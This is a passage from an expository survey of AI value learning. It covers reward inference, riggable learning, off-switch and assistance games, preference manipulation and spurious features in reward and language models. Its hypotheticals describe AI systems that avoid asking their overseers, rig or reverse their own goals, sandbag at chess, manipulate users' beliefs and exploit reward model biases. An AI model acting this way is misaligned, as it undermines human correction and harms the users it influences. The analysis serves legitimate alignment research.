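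Any reward function R can be paired with a planner that fits a person's behavior, because the planner can ignore R and output the person's policy π. So even an AI that could predict everything a person would ever do could attribute any values to them.

Their poker example is more realistic. Alice holds a very strong hand that Bob can beat only with four tens, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she would probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his confidence that he would probably win. Her call is consistent with both goals, even though they are exact opposites.

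Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair, and find that three absurd pairs do very well:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner outputs their behaviour anyway.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
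- The person wants to avoid everything they do, and always fails.

A program for any pair that fits a person's behaviour can compute that behaviour by applying the planner p to the reward function R, and a few more instructions turn the behaviour into one of the absurd pairs. If the sensible pair takes a million bits and the extra instructions take 100, each absurd pair takes at most 1,000,100 bits. Reversing both the planner and the reward function adds almost nothing to the program's length, so we can't even use simplicity to tell a person's values from their exact opposite.

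The proof assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the sensible pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is longer than the absurd ones because it has to include the size of every bias. A common way of favouring simplicity halves an explanation's probability for each extra bit of length. If the sensible pair were just 20 bits longer, it would be about a million times less probable than an absurd one.

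People do work out what others want, and often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share what they call normative assumptions, which nobody could learn from observation alone, about what reasonable behaviour looks like and which values are likely. This seems right, and it makes the result less bleak. Even a rough assumption that people are usually better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the reversed pair. But a designer has to supply the assumption, and a poor one lets irrelevant facts affect what is valued.

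Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An AI that modeled these people as rational would have to conclude that chocolate is worth more to someone whose number ends in high digits. To avoid this, its model must treat the digits as irrelevant and also account for how strongly they affect each purchase, since the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

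The designer could ask people which of their own choices were mistakes, but even the order of survey questions can change how people assess their own values. An irrelevant fact may therefore also influence the assumption meant to keep such facts out.

### Choosing whom to ask

Suppose a household robot adopts whatever goal it is given by the first person it asks. Ann would tell it to tidy the kitchen, and Ben would tell it to clear the attic. The robot can score 10 on Ann's goal but only 2 on Ben's. If it tries to maximize its score, it will ask Ann first. It then tidies the kitchen because it can score higher on that goal, regardless of which job the household needs done.

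*Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) gives a grimmer example, based on a sketch by the comedian Eddie Izzard. An AI is evenly divided between valuing cakes and valuing deaths. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask its programmer which is right, though it already knows she will say "cake". If it asks, it will value only cake, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, it will remain evenly divided, so three deaths will score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. The AI therefore avoids asking, because it scores higher that way.

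A badly designed AI that judged its future actions by its present values would avoid the question even without knowing the answer. If it asked, it would have a 50% chance of baking a cake, which it now values at 0.5, and a 50% chance of causing three deaths, which it now values at 1.5. The average is 1, which is less than the 1.5 it would get by causing the deaths without asking. The AI avoids this mistake if it judges each future by the values it will have then, because asking scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, but this doesn't help when it knows what she will say.

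Armstrong's solution applies a rule about evidence to values. If you are certain that tomorrow's test will show you have measles, you should already believe you have measles. Similarly, an AI that is certain it will hear "cake" should already value only cake. More generally, no action should change the probability the AI expects, on average, to give each set of values. Armstrong calls this "conservation of expected ethics".

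Armstrong shows that this rule isn't quite enough. Suppose the AI knows it can make three of one thing and one of the other, but not yet which is which. If its programmer will say that the harder one to make is the right one, the AI will score 1 by listening instead of 1.5, so it has a reason not to listen. Yet the rule is satisfied, because the probability of each set of values stays at a half on average. Armstrong therefore requires the rule to hold given any further fact, such as the fact that cakes are hard to make. Once the AI learns that fact, it must value only cakes, whether or not it has listened.

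### Unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, state two conditions of this kind for any AI that learns its goal while acting on it. Let h be what the AI has done and observed so far, and H a complete history of its actions and observations. A policy π is the AI's rule for choosing actions, μ is a possible environment, and ξ is the AI's initial probabilities for different environments. The learning process ρ gives the probability of each reward function R after a complete history. The reward function the AI has learned, on average, is then

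e(H) = Σ P(R | H, ρ) R

where the sum is over reward functions.

- **Unriggable:** for every h, the sum Σ P(H | h, π, ξ) e(H) over complete histories is the same for every policy π. Nothing the AI does can change the reward function it expects to learn.
- **Uninfluenceable:** there is a rule η, which gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that P(R | H, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) P(μ | H, ξ), where the sum is over environments. The AI's actions can help it find out which environment it is in, but the environment alone determines the goal.

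In the main example, a child asks one parent which career to pursue and accepts the answer. The child can score 10 by pursuing banking and 1 by pursuing medicine. Whether the learning process meets the conditions depends on what the child believes about the parents.

Suppose a child decides which career to pursue by asking one parent. If the mother would certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the learning process is riggable, because the child can determine the answer by choosing whom to ask. If both parents would give the same answer but the child doesn't know what it is, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either parent only reveals an answer that was already settled.

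The child may instead think that all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Asking either parent then gives a half chance of each career, so the process is unriggable. But it is influenceable, because no η can match what the child learns from both parents. In the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", η would have to make banking certain to match the mother's answer and medicine certain to match the father's.

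An AI can exploit this gap. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an AI plays white or black at chess, and the AI is given the goal of making its own side win. Before the toss, the AI can reverse its goal, so that it will want the other side to win. The chance that it ends up wanting white to win is a half either way, so the process is unriggable. But losing at chess is much easier than winning, so the AI reverses its goal and then loses on purpose.

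A riggable process can also lead an agent to choose an action that scores worse under every possible reward function. Suppose the child loses a point by asking the mother, whichever career is right. Asking the father would then be better for a future banker (10 instead of 9) and for a future doctor (1 instead of 0). The child asks the mother anyway, because asking her leads to being a banker with 9 points, while asking the father leads to being a doctor with 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that every riggable process can produce this kind of loss under some relabelling of its reward functions.

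Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. A partial converse also holds. If we allow enough possible environments, every unriggable process has the same average reward functions as some uninfluenceable one. For the child who finds all four combinations of the parents' answers equally likely, the equivalent uninfluenceable process uses odd goals. When both parents would say "banker", the goal is 1.5 times the banker's reward minus 0.5 times the doctor's, and when they would disagree, it is half of each. A child who hears "banker" from the mother doesn't know whether the father would agree, and the average of the two goals is exactly the banker's reward.

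This result makes uninfluenceability less reassuring. Two processes with the same average reward functions lead to the same best behaviour, so some uninfluenceable process would also make the chess player reverse its goal. That process has to include environments in which how the coin lands depends on whether the AI reversed its goal, and it assigns strange goals to those environments. The definition requires facts about the environment to determine the goal, but it doesn't restrict which facts.

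*Learning and manipulating learning*, which explains these results informally, makes a similar point with the riddle of two guards, one who always lies and one who always tells the truth. An AI that picks a guard at random, asks what people want, and believes the answer is learning properly by these standards, even though it believes the liar half the time. An AI that first tries to work out which guard is truthful, and plans to believe that guard once it is sure, isn't learning properly, because it can avoid becoming sure if it expects an inconvenient answer.

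A commenter there gives an example that recalls Hibbard's smiles. Suppose an AI is certain that its goal is for its teacher to smile as much as possible. The AI can't rig what it learns about its goal, because it has nothing left to learn, but it still has a strong motive to drug the teacher.

### Asking what people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues show how to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If we tell an AI to maximize whatever reward someone will write in an envelope in an hour, it can write the reward itself. It gains nothing by tampering with the envelope if we instead tell it to maximize what that person *would have* written had we never switched it on.

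They tested this idea in a small grid, with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, the father one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. Each step costs 0.1. The ordinary agent adopts the career that the first parent it meets recommends, and stays evenly divided if it meets neither. The counterfactual agent adopts the career that the mother would have recommended if it had gone straight to her. Armstrong and colleagues treat her answer as correct, which gives these scores:

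| What the agent believes about the parents | Ordinary agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| Mother would say "banker", father "doctor" | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both would say "doctor" | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| They agree, but on either career | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the ordinary agent walks to the mother to hear an answer it already knows, because banking becomes its goal only once it hears that answer. In the second, it avoids both parents and heads for the money. It expects to score 4.9 because it still gives banking half the weight, but by the correct standard it receives only the penalty for the step. In the third row, it asks the father because he is closer, although he and the mother disagree half the time.

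The counterfactual agent does at least as well in every row, but only because the designers decided in advance that the mother's answer was correct. If they had chosen the father, the same method would have given his answer the same authority. The method prevents the AI from choosing between the parents, but doesn't show which is right. It also makes the process harder to correct later. Armstrong and colleagues think a process that people can modify while the AI is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want to avoid rigging have to settle much beforehand.

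### Making the AI indifferent

Another remedy lets people change the AI's goal but removes its reason to care whether they do. Armstrong's 2015 paper describes an agent that purely maximizes one utility function before a change and another afterwards, and gains nothing by blocking or encouraging the change.

Suppose a robot expects to score 10 if it keeps its present goal and 2 if its owner gives it a new one. If the designer adds 8 points whenever the owner makes the change, the robot expects 10 either way, so it has no reason to hide from its owner or to provoke a change.

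But an indifferent robot has no reason to help anyone change its goal either. If the button for changing its goal stopped working, it would gain nothing by reporting the fault, and it would not give up even a tenth of a point to ask whether its present goal was a mistake. Armstrong suggests the agent as a template for others that actively want to learn. He also limits its indifference to changes it has been programmed to accept, because otherwise it would not resist a burglar who tried to give it new goals. The designer therefore still has to specify which changes are legitimate.

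### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the AI has an incentive to learn what a person prefers, because its goal is to satisfy those preferences and it is uncertain what they are. It treats the person's behaviour as evidence. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) uses this idea to explain why an AI might let people switch it off. In the paper's game, the AI can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let the person decide.

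The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates the game with an assistant called Rob, who may book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob's estimate of the booking's value to her is spread evenly between −40 and 60, so booking without asking has an expected value of 10. If Rob asks, there is a 60 percent chance that Alice will approve, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average. If she refuses, she gets 0. Asking therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 30 = 18. Even if the range is −10 to 90, asking is slightly better, at 40.5 against 40.

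Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how much this depends on Alice's answer being reliable. Suppose that with probability ε the answer Rob hears is the opposite of what she prefers, perhaps because Rob mishears her or she is deceiving herself. When the value lies between −10 and 90, asking is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books without asking if ε is above about 1.2 percent. When it lies between −40 and 60, asking is worth 18 − 26ε, and Rob should ask unless ε is above about 31 percent. Whether Rob lets Alice decide can therefore depend on Rob's initial guess about hotels.

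Neth accepts that a confident assistant like Rob can reasonably ignore an unreliable answer sometimes, if its initial probabilities are reasonable. But assistance games were attractive because designers would not have to specify human preferences correctly, and specifying the right initial probabilities is presumably just as hard. If an AI is confident that people won't mind a plan that stops climate change but turns the sky permanently orange, it may carry out the plan without asking.

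Neth also questions whether an AI would always want to learn. The proof that free information never makes a decision worse on average assumes that the AI maximizes expected utility and is certain it will update its probabilities correctly. An AI that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may refuse information that might mislead it. Updating is also so hard to compute that an AI could reasonably doubt it will always do so correctly.

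This is a strong objection to the guarantee that proponents of assistance games hoped for. It is weaker against the modest claim that uncertainty about human preferences makes an AI more willing to ask, since Rob asks in both versions of the hotel case as long as Alice is reliable enough.

Later work makes the game more realistic in other ways. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let the AI know things that the person doesn't. They find that allowing limited communication never lowers the pair's expected payoff, but can make the AI defer less. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers people who can't compare some of their options, perhaps because they have several utility functions in mind. Such a person has no single ranking of the options for an AI to learn.

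### Preferences that an AI can change

The hotel example also assumes that Rob's question doesn't change Alice's preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when an AI can change a person's preferences, as in Yudkowsky's example of the rewired programmer. In the paper, θ stands for a person's state of mind, and the same event can have a different reward R_θ in each state. A designer must then choose which state of mind to use when scoring an event.

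The main example is Bob, who wants an AI never to show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him one, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and wants to see more. Showing him a conspiracy theory scores −100 by his original preferences and 100 by his new ones. If the AI scores each moment by the preferences Bob has at the time, three conspiracy theories in a row score −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so over three or more steps the AI will convert him.

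The obvious solution is to score everything by the preferences Bob has at the start. The AI then leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, it will keep him that way, and will try to convert him back if he changes his mind.

This solution doesn't even stop the AI from changing people. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he does nothing about it and would hate it if he became one. An AI that scores everything by his present ambition will push him to become a poet and to remain one, however miserable he becomes. This changes his preferences as a side effect, though the AI gains nothing from the change.

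They compare eight ways of choosing the preferences:

| Preferences used to score events | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | The AI converts Bob |
| Those the person has at the end | The AI may use any means to change them first |
| Those the person has at the start | The AI preserves old mistakes and makes Derek miserable |
| Those the person would have had without the AI | Nobody gets credit for improving on them, and Derek's problem remains |
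| Those at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often the AI can only do nothing |
| Those at the moment, looking one step ahead | The AI offers clickbait |
| One set that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| All the sets the person could come to have, each of which must rate the AI as no worse than doing nothing | Often the AI can only do nothing |

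Planning only one step ahead prevents slow manipulation, but it leaves out the annoyance people feel after they open clickbait. Planning further ahead takes that annoyance into account but makes slow manipulation worthwhile, so no planning horizon is safe in every case.

The last row is the most cautious. It allows a change in someone's preferences only if the person they were and the person they become both think it is worthwhile. Bob's two sets of preferences disagree about every conspiracy theory, so the AI has to leave him alone. That is good for Bob, but a teacher who had to satisfy every possible pupil in this way might never teach anything.

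Carroll and colleagues use small invented examples and assume that the AI knows exactly how each action would change a person. The examples show that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people without any theory of which preferences count still manage to help friends whose preferences change.

### When a change is evidence

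Some changes in people's values are good evidence that they were mistaken before. If Alice stops wanting fried food after reading her blood test, an assistant should take her new preference seriously, but not if she stops because the assistant drugged her. The assistant sees her preference change in both cases, so it needs a way to distinguish them.

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that an AI overrides someone's values, represented as a reward function, if it puts them in a situation where their behaviour scores much worse by that function than it could have. Manipulative advertising does this, but informative advertising needn't. They admit that the definition has no natural baseline. People are often irrational when nobody interferes with them, so an AI that left them alone would also count as overriding their values. To avoid that, it would have a reason to take control of them and make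 them perfectly rational.

Doubt about what people want can make this worse. Suppose an AI is 99 percent sure that Alice's original values are the right ones, and can score 10 on them by leaving her alone. Changing her values would score 9.5 on the original ones and 100 on the new ones. The expected score for changing them is 0.99 × 9.5 + 0.01 × 100 = 10.405, so the AI changes them.

Carroll and colleagues count an influence as clearly beneficial if all the preferences a person could come to have favour it. When those preferences conflict, they think we may not be able to tell from the rewards alone which should count, because the influence can seem desirable when the same rewards are given a different story. Suppose the AI is teaching Bob the piano. He hates the first lesson, which scores −100, and loves every later one, each of which scores 100. Many people would then want the AI to continue,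 although the rewards are exactly the same as in the conspiracy theory example.

Two comparisons can help show whether Alice's new preference depends on relevant facts. In the first, we change the facts about her health and keep everything else the same. If she would have kept eating fried food after a better blood test, her new preference depends on something relevant. In the second, we keep her health the same and change which food is easiest for the assistant to order. If her preference would have changed too, the assistant's convenience has decided what she values. This test allows an assistant to change people's minds as long as the result depends on relevant facts and not on the assistant's convenience. Uninfluenceable learning, read strictly, might not allow that.

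The test is least reliable for an assistant that tells Alice only the truth but chooses which truths to tell, because her preference may then depend on both her health and the assistant's convenience. The test also gives no clear answer about the piano, since there may be no fact about music that makes Bob's new enthusiasm correct. And someone has to decide beforehand that blood tests are relevant to what Alice should eat and that the assistant's convenience isn't. This is a normative assumption that can't be inferred from her behaviour.

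## Irrelevant features in reward models and language models

Developers train language models on human writing and then on human ratings, and both contain many patterns that have nothing to do with right and wrong. A spurious feature correlates with the right answer in the training data but doesn't make it right, like the cloudy weather that correlated with tanks in Yudkowsky's story. Nobody can read a model's values directly from its billions of internal numbers, so researchers test models with matched pairs of moral questions.

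### Answering "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, put 22 realistic dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. In other dilemmas they had a stronger omission bias, a tendency to favour doing nothing over acting. In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the omission bias again. Unlike people, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", so those models' decisions depended on the wording of the question.

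We can separate the two biases by asking about the same choice in two ways. Suppose someone has discovered a colleague's fraud. A model biased towards inaction will answer "no" to "Should I report it?" and "yes" to "Should I keep quiet?", while a model biased towards the word "no" will answer "no" to both, advising the person first to keep quiet and then to report the fraud.

The omission bias isn't clearly a mistake, since many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The preference for "no" is much harder to defend. According to 404 Media, Cheung and her co-authors suspect that companies introduce or amplify it when they train models to behave like good chatbots.

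Researchers can cancel this kind of bias by averaging a model's answers across the two wordings. If a model would favour keeping quiet 60 percent of the time, and a bias towards "no" adds 15 points to that answer, it will favour keeping quiet 75 percent of the time when "no" means keeping quiet and 45 percent when "yes" does. The average is 60 percent, but someone who asks for advice usually asks only once, so the bias remains in the answer they get.

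In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) found that models' moral judgements were highly sensitive to changes such as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They conclude that earlier claims about how closely models agree with people can't be upheld.

### Rewording everyday dilemmas

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Another model rewrote each post in 11 ways while keeping the conflict the same. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B then decided who was at fault: the narrator, the other person, both or neither. On a smaller sample, van Nuenen and Sachdeva also changed the instructions and left the posts alone.

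| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (any disagreement among three runs) | 8.3% |
| Small edits, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| A sentence meant to win or lose sympathy | 10.8% |
| A different narrative point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Same instructions, moved to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the post | 55.0% |

The system prompt is the part of a model's input where developers usually put standing instructions. Moving the instructions there changed more than a fifth of the verdicts, even though it added no moral evidence.

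van Nuenen and Sachdeva treat the small edits as harmless, because 7.5 percent is within the models' ordinary inconsistency. This comparison is too generous. The 8.3 percent counts every post on which any of three runs disagreed, while each reworded post had only one run in which to differ. If one run in a hundred goes astray at random, about three sets of three in a hundred will contain a disagreement. GPT-4.1 changed 7.3 percent of its verdicts after small edits, although its three runs disagreed on only 3.9 percent of the original posts. The time of day or a stray sentence probably does have a small effect.

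The 55 percent figure probably overstates the models' moral inconsistency. Without instructions, the models often gave practical advice and no verdict, and another model had to sort their replies into categories. When two people sorted a sample of these replies, they agreed on only 66 percent. Even so, the models blamed the narrator alone much less often without instructions, in 9.2 percent of cases compared with 38.2 percent with the usual instructions.

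In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink tea because caffeine made her anxious. Three of the four models originally blamed nobody, but when the question at the end was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four blamed him. Across the dataset, this kind of self-defence slightly increased the narrator's share of blame, whereas a flattering model would have agreed with the narrator.

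Someone could argue that these models were relying on a relevant fact, because a man who is sure he did nothing wrong may be less considerate than one who asks. Still, it seems unreasonable for a person's blame to depend on whether they write "I" or "she". A third-person account may seem more reliable, since people tend to describe their own quarrels in a way that favours them, but the rewritten post contained the same story, and nobody had checked it for accuracy.

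Reasoning at length before answering didn't remove the problem. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested four models that do this, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, and 19.4 percent of the models' verdicts changed.

### Bad smells and close relatives

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) added one of 60 distractors, each a short unrelated story or picture, to moral questions. The stories could be pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). The researchers tested GPT-4.1 and three smaller models with three or four billion parameters each.

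On easy questions, such as whether to help or ignore someone who has just been hit by a car, unpleasant stories lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of choosing the right action by more than 30 percentage points on average. Pleasant and neutral stories also lowered it. Compared with neutral stories, unpleasant ones lowered the probability by at most slightly more than 10 points in any model, so most of Llama's drop came from adding a story, whether or not it was unpleasant. Several of the effects on GPT-4.1 were not statistically significant.

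Telling the models to ignore morally irrelevant context didn't reliably help, and it made two of the small models more sensitive to that context. Letting models reason first reduced the effect on easy questions but didn't eliminate it. Qwen3-4B, for example, reasoned that a story about an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood, which could influence their decision. It seems to have been predicting what a person would do rather than working out what they should do.

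Other features are harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, varied 302 dilemmas in which someone could break a moral rule for a good reason. They turned strangers into relatives, described suffering vividly, or spelled out the benefits of breaking the rule. Nearly all of the 22 models they tested became more willing to break it, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points.

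In a survey, 132 people also became more willing to break the rule, by 12.2 points when relatives replaced strangers, 10.5 points when suffering was described vividly, and 8.3 points when benefits were stated. On average, the models responded most to the stated benefits.

Whether these changes are errors depends on the moral theory. An impartialist will object to a model that gives relatives priority, while someone who believes in special ties will object to a model that ignores those ties. The effect of vivid description is easier to judge if the description adds no facts about how much anyone suffers. But it may remind a reader of something they had overlooked, in which case the verdict after the vivid description is the better one.

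### Trading lives across countries

Most people would agree that someone's nationality doesn't affect how bad it is for them to die. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' choices reflect this. They asked models to choose between two outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, so that a model that always answered "A" would appear indifferent.

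They then looked for utilities that would explain the choices. On their model, the utility of each outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two outcomes differ by 1 in average utility and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the better one about 84 percent of the time.

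To compare lives, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country X and number of lives N:

U_X(N) = a_X ln(N) + b_X

Suppose a is 1 for both Japan and the United States, and b is 2.3 for Japan and 0 for the United States. Saving one person in Japan then has a utility of 2.3, about the same as saving ten people in the United States, which has a utility of ln(10). This ten-to-one exchange rate is roughly what they report for GPT-4o. GPT-4o also valued lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. They note that the model may deny having such preferences if asked directly.

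Arctotherium later used a similar method in *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* to compare how models value lives by race and sex. Of the models tested, only Grok 4 Fast valued them approximately equally.

There are several reasons to doubt the exact rates. The prompt asks which state of the world the model would prefer, but doesn't state that the people in the other option will die. A model might treat the options as two pieces of news and choose the more surprising one. The rates also come from fitted curves, so we can't infer from a rate of ten to one that GPT-4o would let ten people die to save one if given that choice.

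The forced choice is also a problem. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) reports that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues don't replicate when a model may say that it is indifferent. A model might use nationality only to break ties, just as someone who has to choose between two identical glasses of water may always take the one on the left but wouldn't pay extra for it. This could explain why the model chooses one Japanese person over one American, but not why it would choose one Japanese person over nine Americans. The objection therefore weakens the evidence for a bias but doesn't explain all of it.

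Khan and colleagues also gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of words. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between real countries. A researcher could therefore conclude that a model has one country's values or another's depending on how the survey numbered its answers.

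### Different rates for different tasks

In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated the utility test with 50 outcomes on five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models had to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. This test and another of how the models ranked countries produced more than 1.2 million choices in total.

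The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed between tasks. The average correlation between the rankings was 0.96, where 1 means an identical order. But for the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate of exchange across the five settings was 2.47 times the lowest. The amount of money a model treated as equal to a life varied by a factor of about 1.9.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 sometimes ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death, depending on the setting. It did so for deaths in six of seven world regions when writing a school essay, two regions when writing a video script, and none in the other settings.

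Part of this could be random variation, because the highest of five noisy measurements is always above the lowest. A ratio also becomes unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero, which may explain why a few rates changed more than a hundredfold. But Trhlik and colleagues checked their country rankings against ordinary noise. With Llama-3.3-70B, changing the task produced significant differences in 37 percent of comparisons, compared with 10 percent for paraphrasing the question and 5 percent for changing the randomness of the output.

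The writing task has no bearing on how much a life is worth, but it affects what a typical author would write. A model writing a Reddit post may make the choice it predicts a Reddit user would make, just as a novelist can write a cruel character without being cruel. Trhlik and colleagues don't try to separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. The difference may not matter much to someone who relies on the output, since a model that ranks patients for a hospital will do the same harm whether it is expressing its own values or imitating an author's.

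### Whether there are values behind the answers

If a model's answers reflected only noise and habits of answering, it would make little sense to criticize its values for depending on irrelevant facts. In *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) defend a similar view of models' personality and attitudes to risk. They gave psychological tests to 56 models and compared the results with those from large samples of people.

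A model that agrees with every statement will look consistently cautious on a caution test made up of ten statements such as "I avoid risks". If five of them are replaced by statements such as "I enjoy danger", the same habit makes the model look cautious on half the test and reckless on the other half. Meyer and colleagues found that the share of items on which a trait and a habit lead to opposite answers almost entirely predicted how reliable a test appeared to be.

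*Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) reaches the milder conclusion that a model's profile depends partly on the prompt. Repeated tests in several languages identified stable differences between models, but a model was harder to recognize from its answers in another language.

The moral experiments support this milder view. A correlation of 0.96 across writing tasks would be very unlikely if the answers were only noise, and Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models named their highest-utility option on more than 60 percent of open-ended questions. Models seem to have fairly stable views about large differences, such as whether a life matters more than a small sum of money. There is much less evidence that any model trades lives between countries at one fixed rate.

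However, noise would still be a problem in a model that gives moral advice. If two people describe the same conflict and the model blames one of them because of random sampling, its verdict still depends on something irrelevant.

### Reward models that favour long answers

Some of these habits may come from the reward models that developers use to turn raters' choices into scores for training. Raters may prefer an answer because it is longer, has neat headings and bullet points, or agrees with them, and the reward model can learn to reward these features whether or not they make the answer better.

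A common formula gives the probability that a rater chooses answer A over answer B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the score. Suppose that when two answers are equally good, raters choose one that is 100 words longer 70 percent of the time. To match this, the reward model has to score the longer answer higher by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Suppose also that raters choose a correct answer over a mistaken one of the same length 90 percent of the time. A mistake then costs ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2.

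If the bonus grows steadily with length, 300 words of padding add about 2.5 to the reward, which is more than the penalty for the mistake. The reward model will therefore score a long, mistaken answer higher than a short, correct one. Raters may never have seen so much padding and might hate it, but the language model will learn to produce it.

Agreement with the user works the same way. If a user thinks he was right to shout at his sister, and raters prefer answers that take the user's side, the reward model learns to score answers higher for telling him he was right. His sister could describe the same quarrel and get the opposite answer, so the verdict depends on who is asking. van Nuenen and Sachdeva cite earlier research in which models endorsed conflicting moral perspectives in nearly half of such cases when they saw opposing accounts.

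### The agent that ran right

An older experiment shows how a spurious feature can become an agent's goal. Researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent often ran past it and continued to the end.

The agent still avoided the obstacles, so it had kept its skill. But "get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour learning one over the other. Armstrong and Mindermann found a similar problem in inferring people's goals from their behaviour.

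Moving the coin around during training is an easy remedy for CoinRun. A designer can do this because she knows that the coin matters regardless of its position.

### Training on matched pairs

The same remedy works for reward models. To remove a preference for length, developers can proceed as follows:

1. Take an answer from the training data.
2. Make a copy that is longer but has the same content.
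3. Label the two answers as equally good.
4. Add many such pairs to the data and train the reward model again.

In the example above, raters chose the longer of two equally good answers 70 percent of the time. If developers add one tied pair for every original pair, the longer answer wins 60 percent of the time, and the bonus for 100 words falls from 0.85 to about 0.41. With three tied pairs for every original one, it falls to about 0.20. The bonus doesn't disappear, because the original ratings are still in the data.

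Developers also need pairs that differ in something relevant, such as a recipe with the right oven temperature and one with the wrong temperature. Otherwise, a reward model could satisfy all the tied pairs by giving every answer the same score.

Changing exactly one feature is difficult. A tool that shortens a recipe may drop the last step, and training on the original and shortened versions will then teach the reward model that the last step doesn't matter. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten dilemmas used by van Nuenen and Sachdeva. They agreed that all 100 preserved the conflict, but only 94 passed every check. Sauter and Schirmer kept only 302 of their initial 680 dilemmas, partly because some changes made no sense, such as adding a relative to a dilemma about one person.

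### Penalizing changes in the score

Instead of adding tied pairs to the ratings, developers can penalize the reward model directly whenever a spurious change alters its score. If x is an answer and x′ is the same answer with padding, they train the model to minimize

prediction error + λ (r(x) − r(x′))²

where λ determines how much the penalty counts. When λ is 0.1, the bonus for 100 words in our example falls from 0.85 to about 0.45. When λ is 1, it falls to about 0.09.

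A language model can exploit even a bonus of 0.09. Making up for a mistake would take about 2,500 words of padding, which no rater would want to read but a model can easily write. The first statue function had the same problem with small weights.

The penalty also makes the reward model worse at predicting raters' choices. If the model ignores length completely, it can do no better than chance at predicting which of two equally good answers raters will choose, so its accuracy on those pairs falls from 70 to 50 percent. A benchmark that treats the raters' choices as correct would therefore give the improved model a lower score. Developers need a separate test in which they decide for themselves which answers are better.

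### Causal reward models

Length can also predict good ratings when raters don't care about it at all. Suppose that experts write long answers and beginners write short ones, and that raters approve all correct answers and no others:

| | Correct and approved | Mistaken and rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 100 long answers | 80 | 20 |
| 100 short answers | 40 | 60 |

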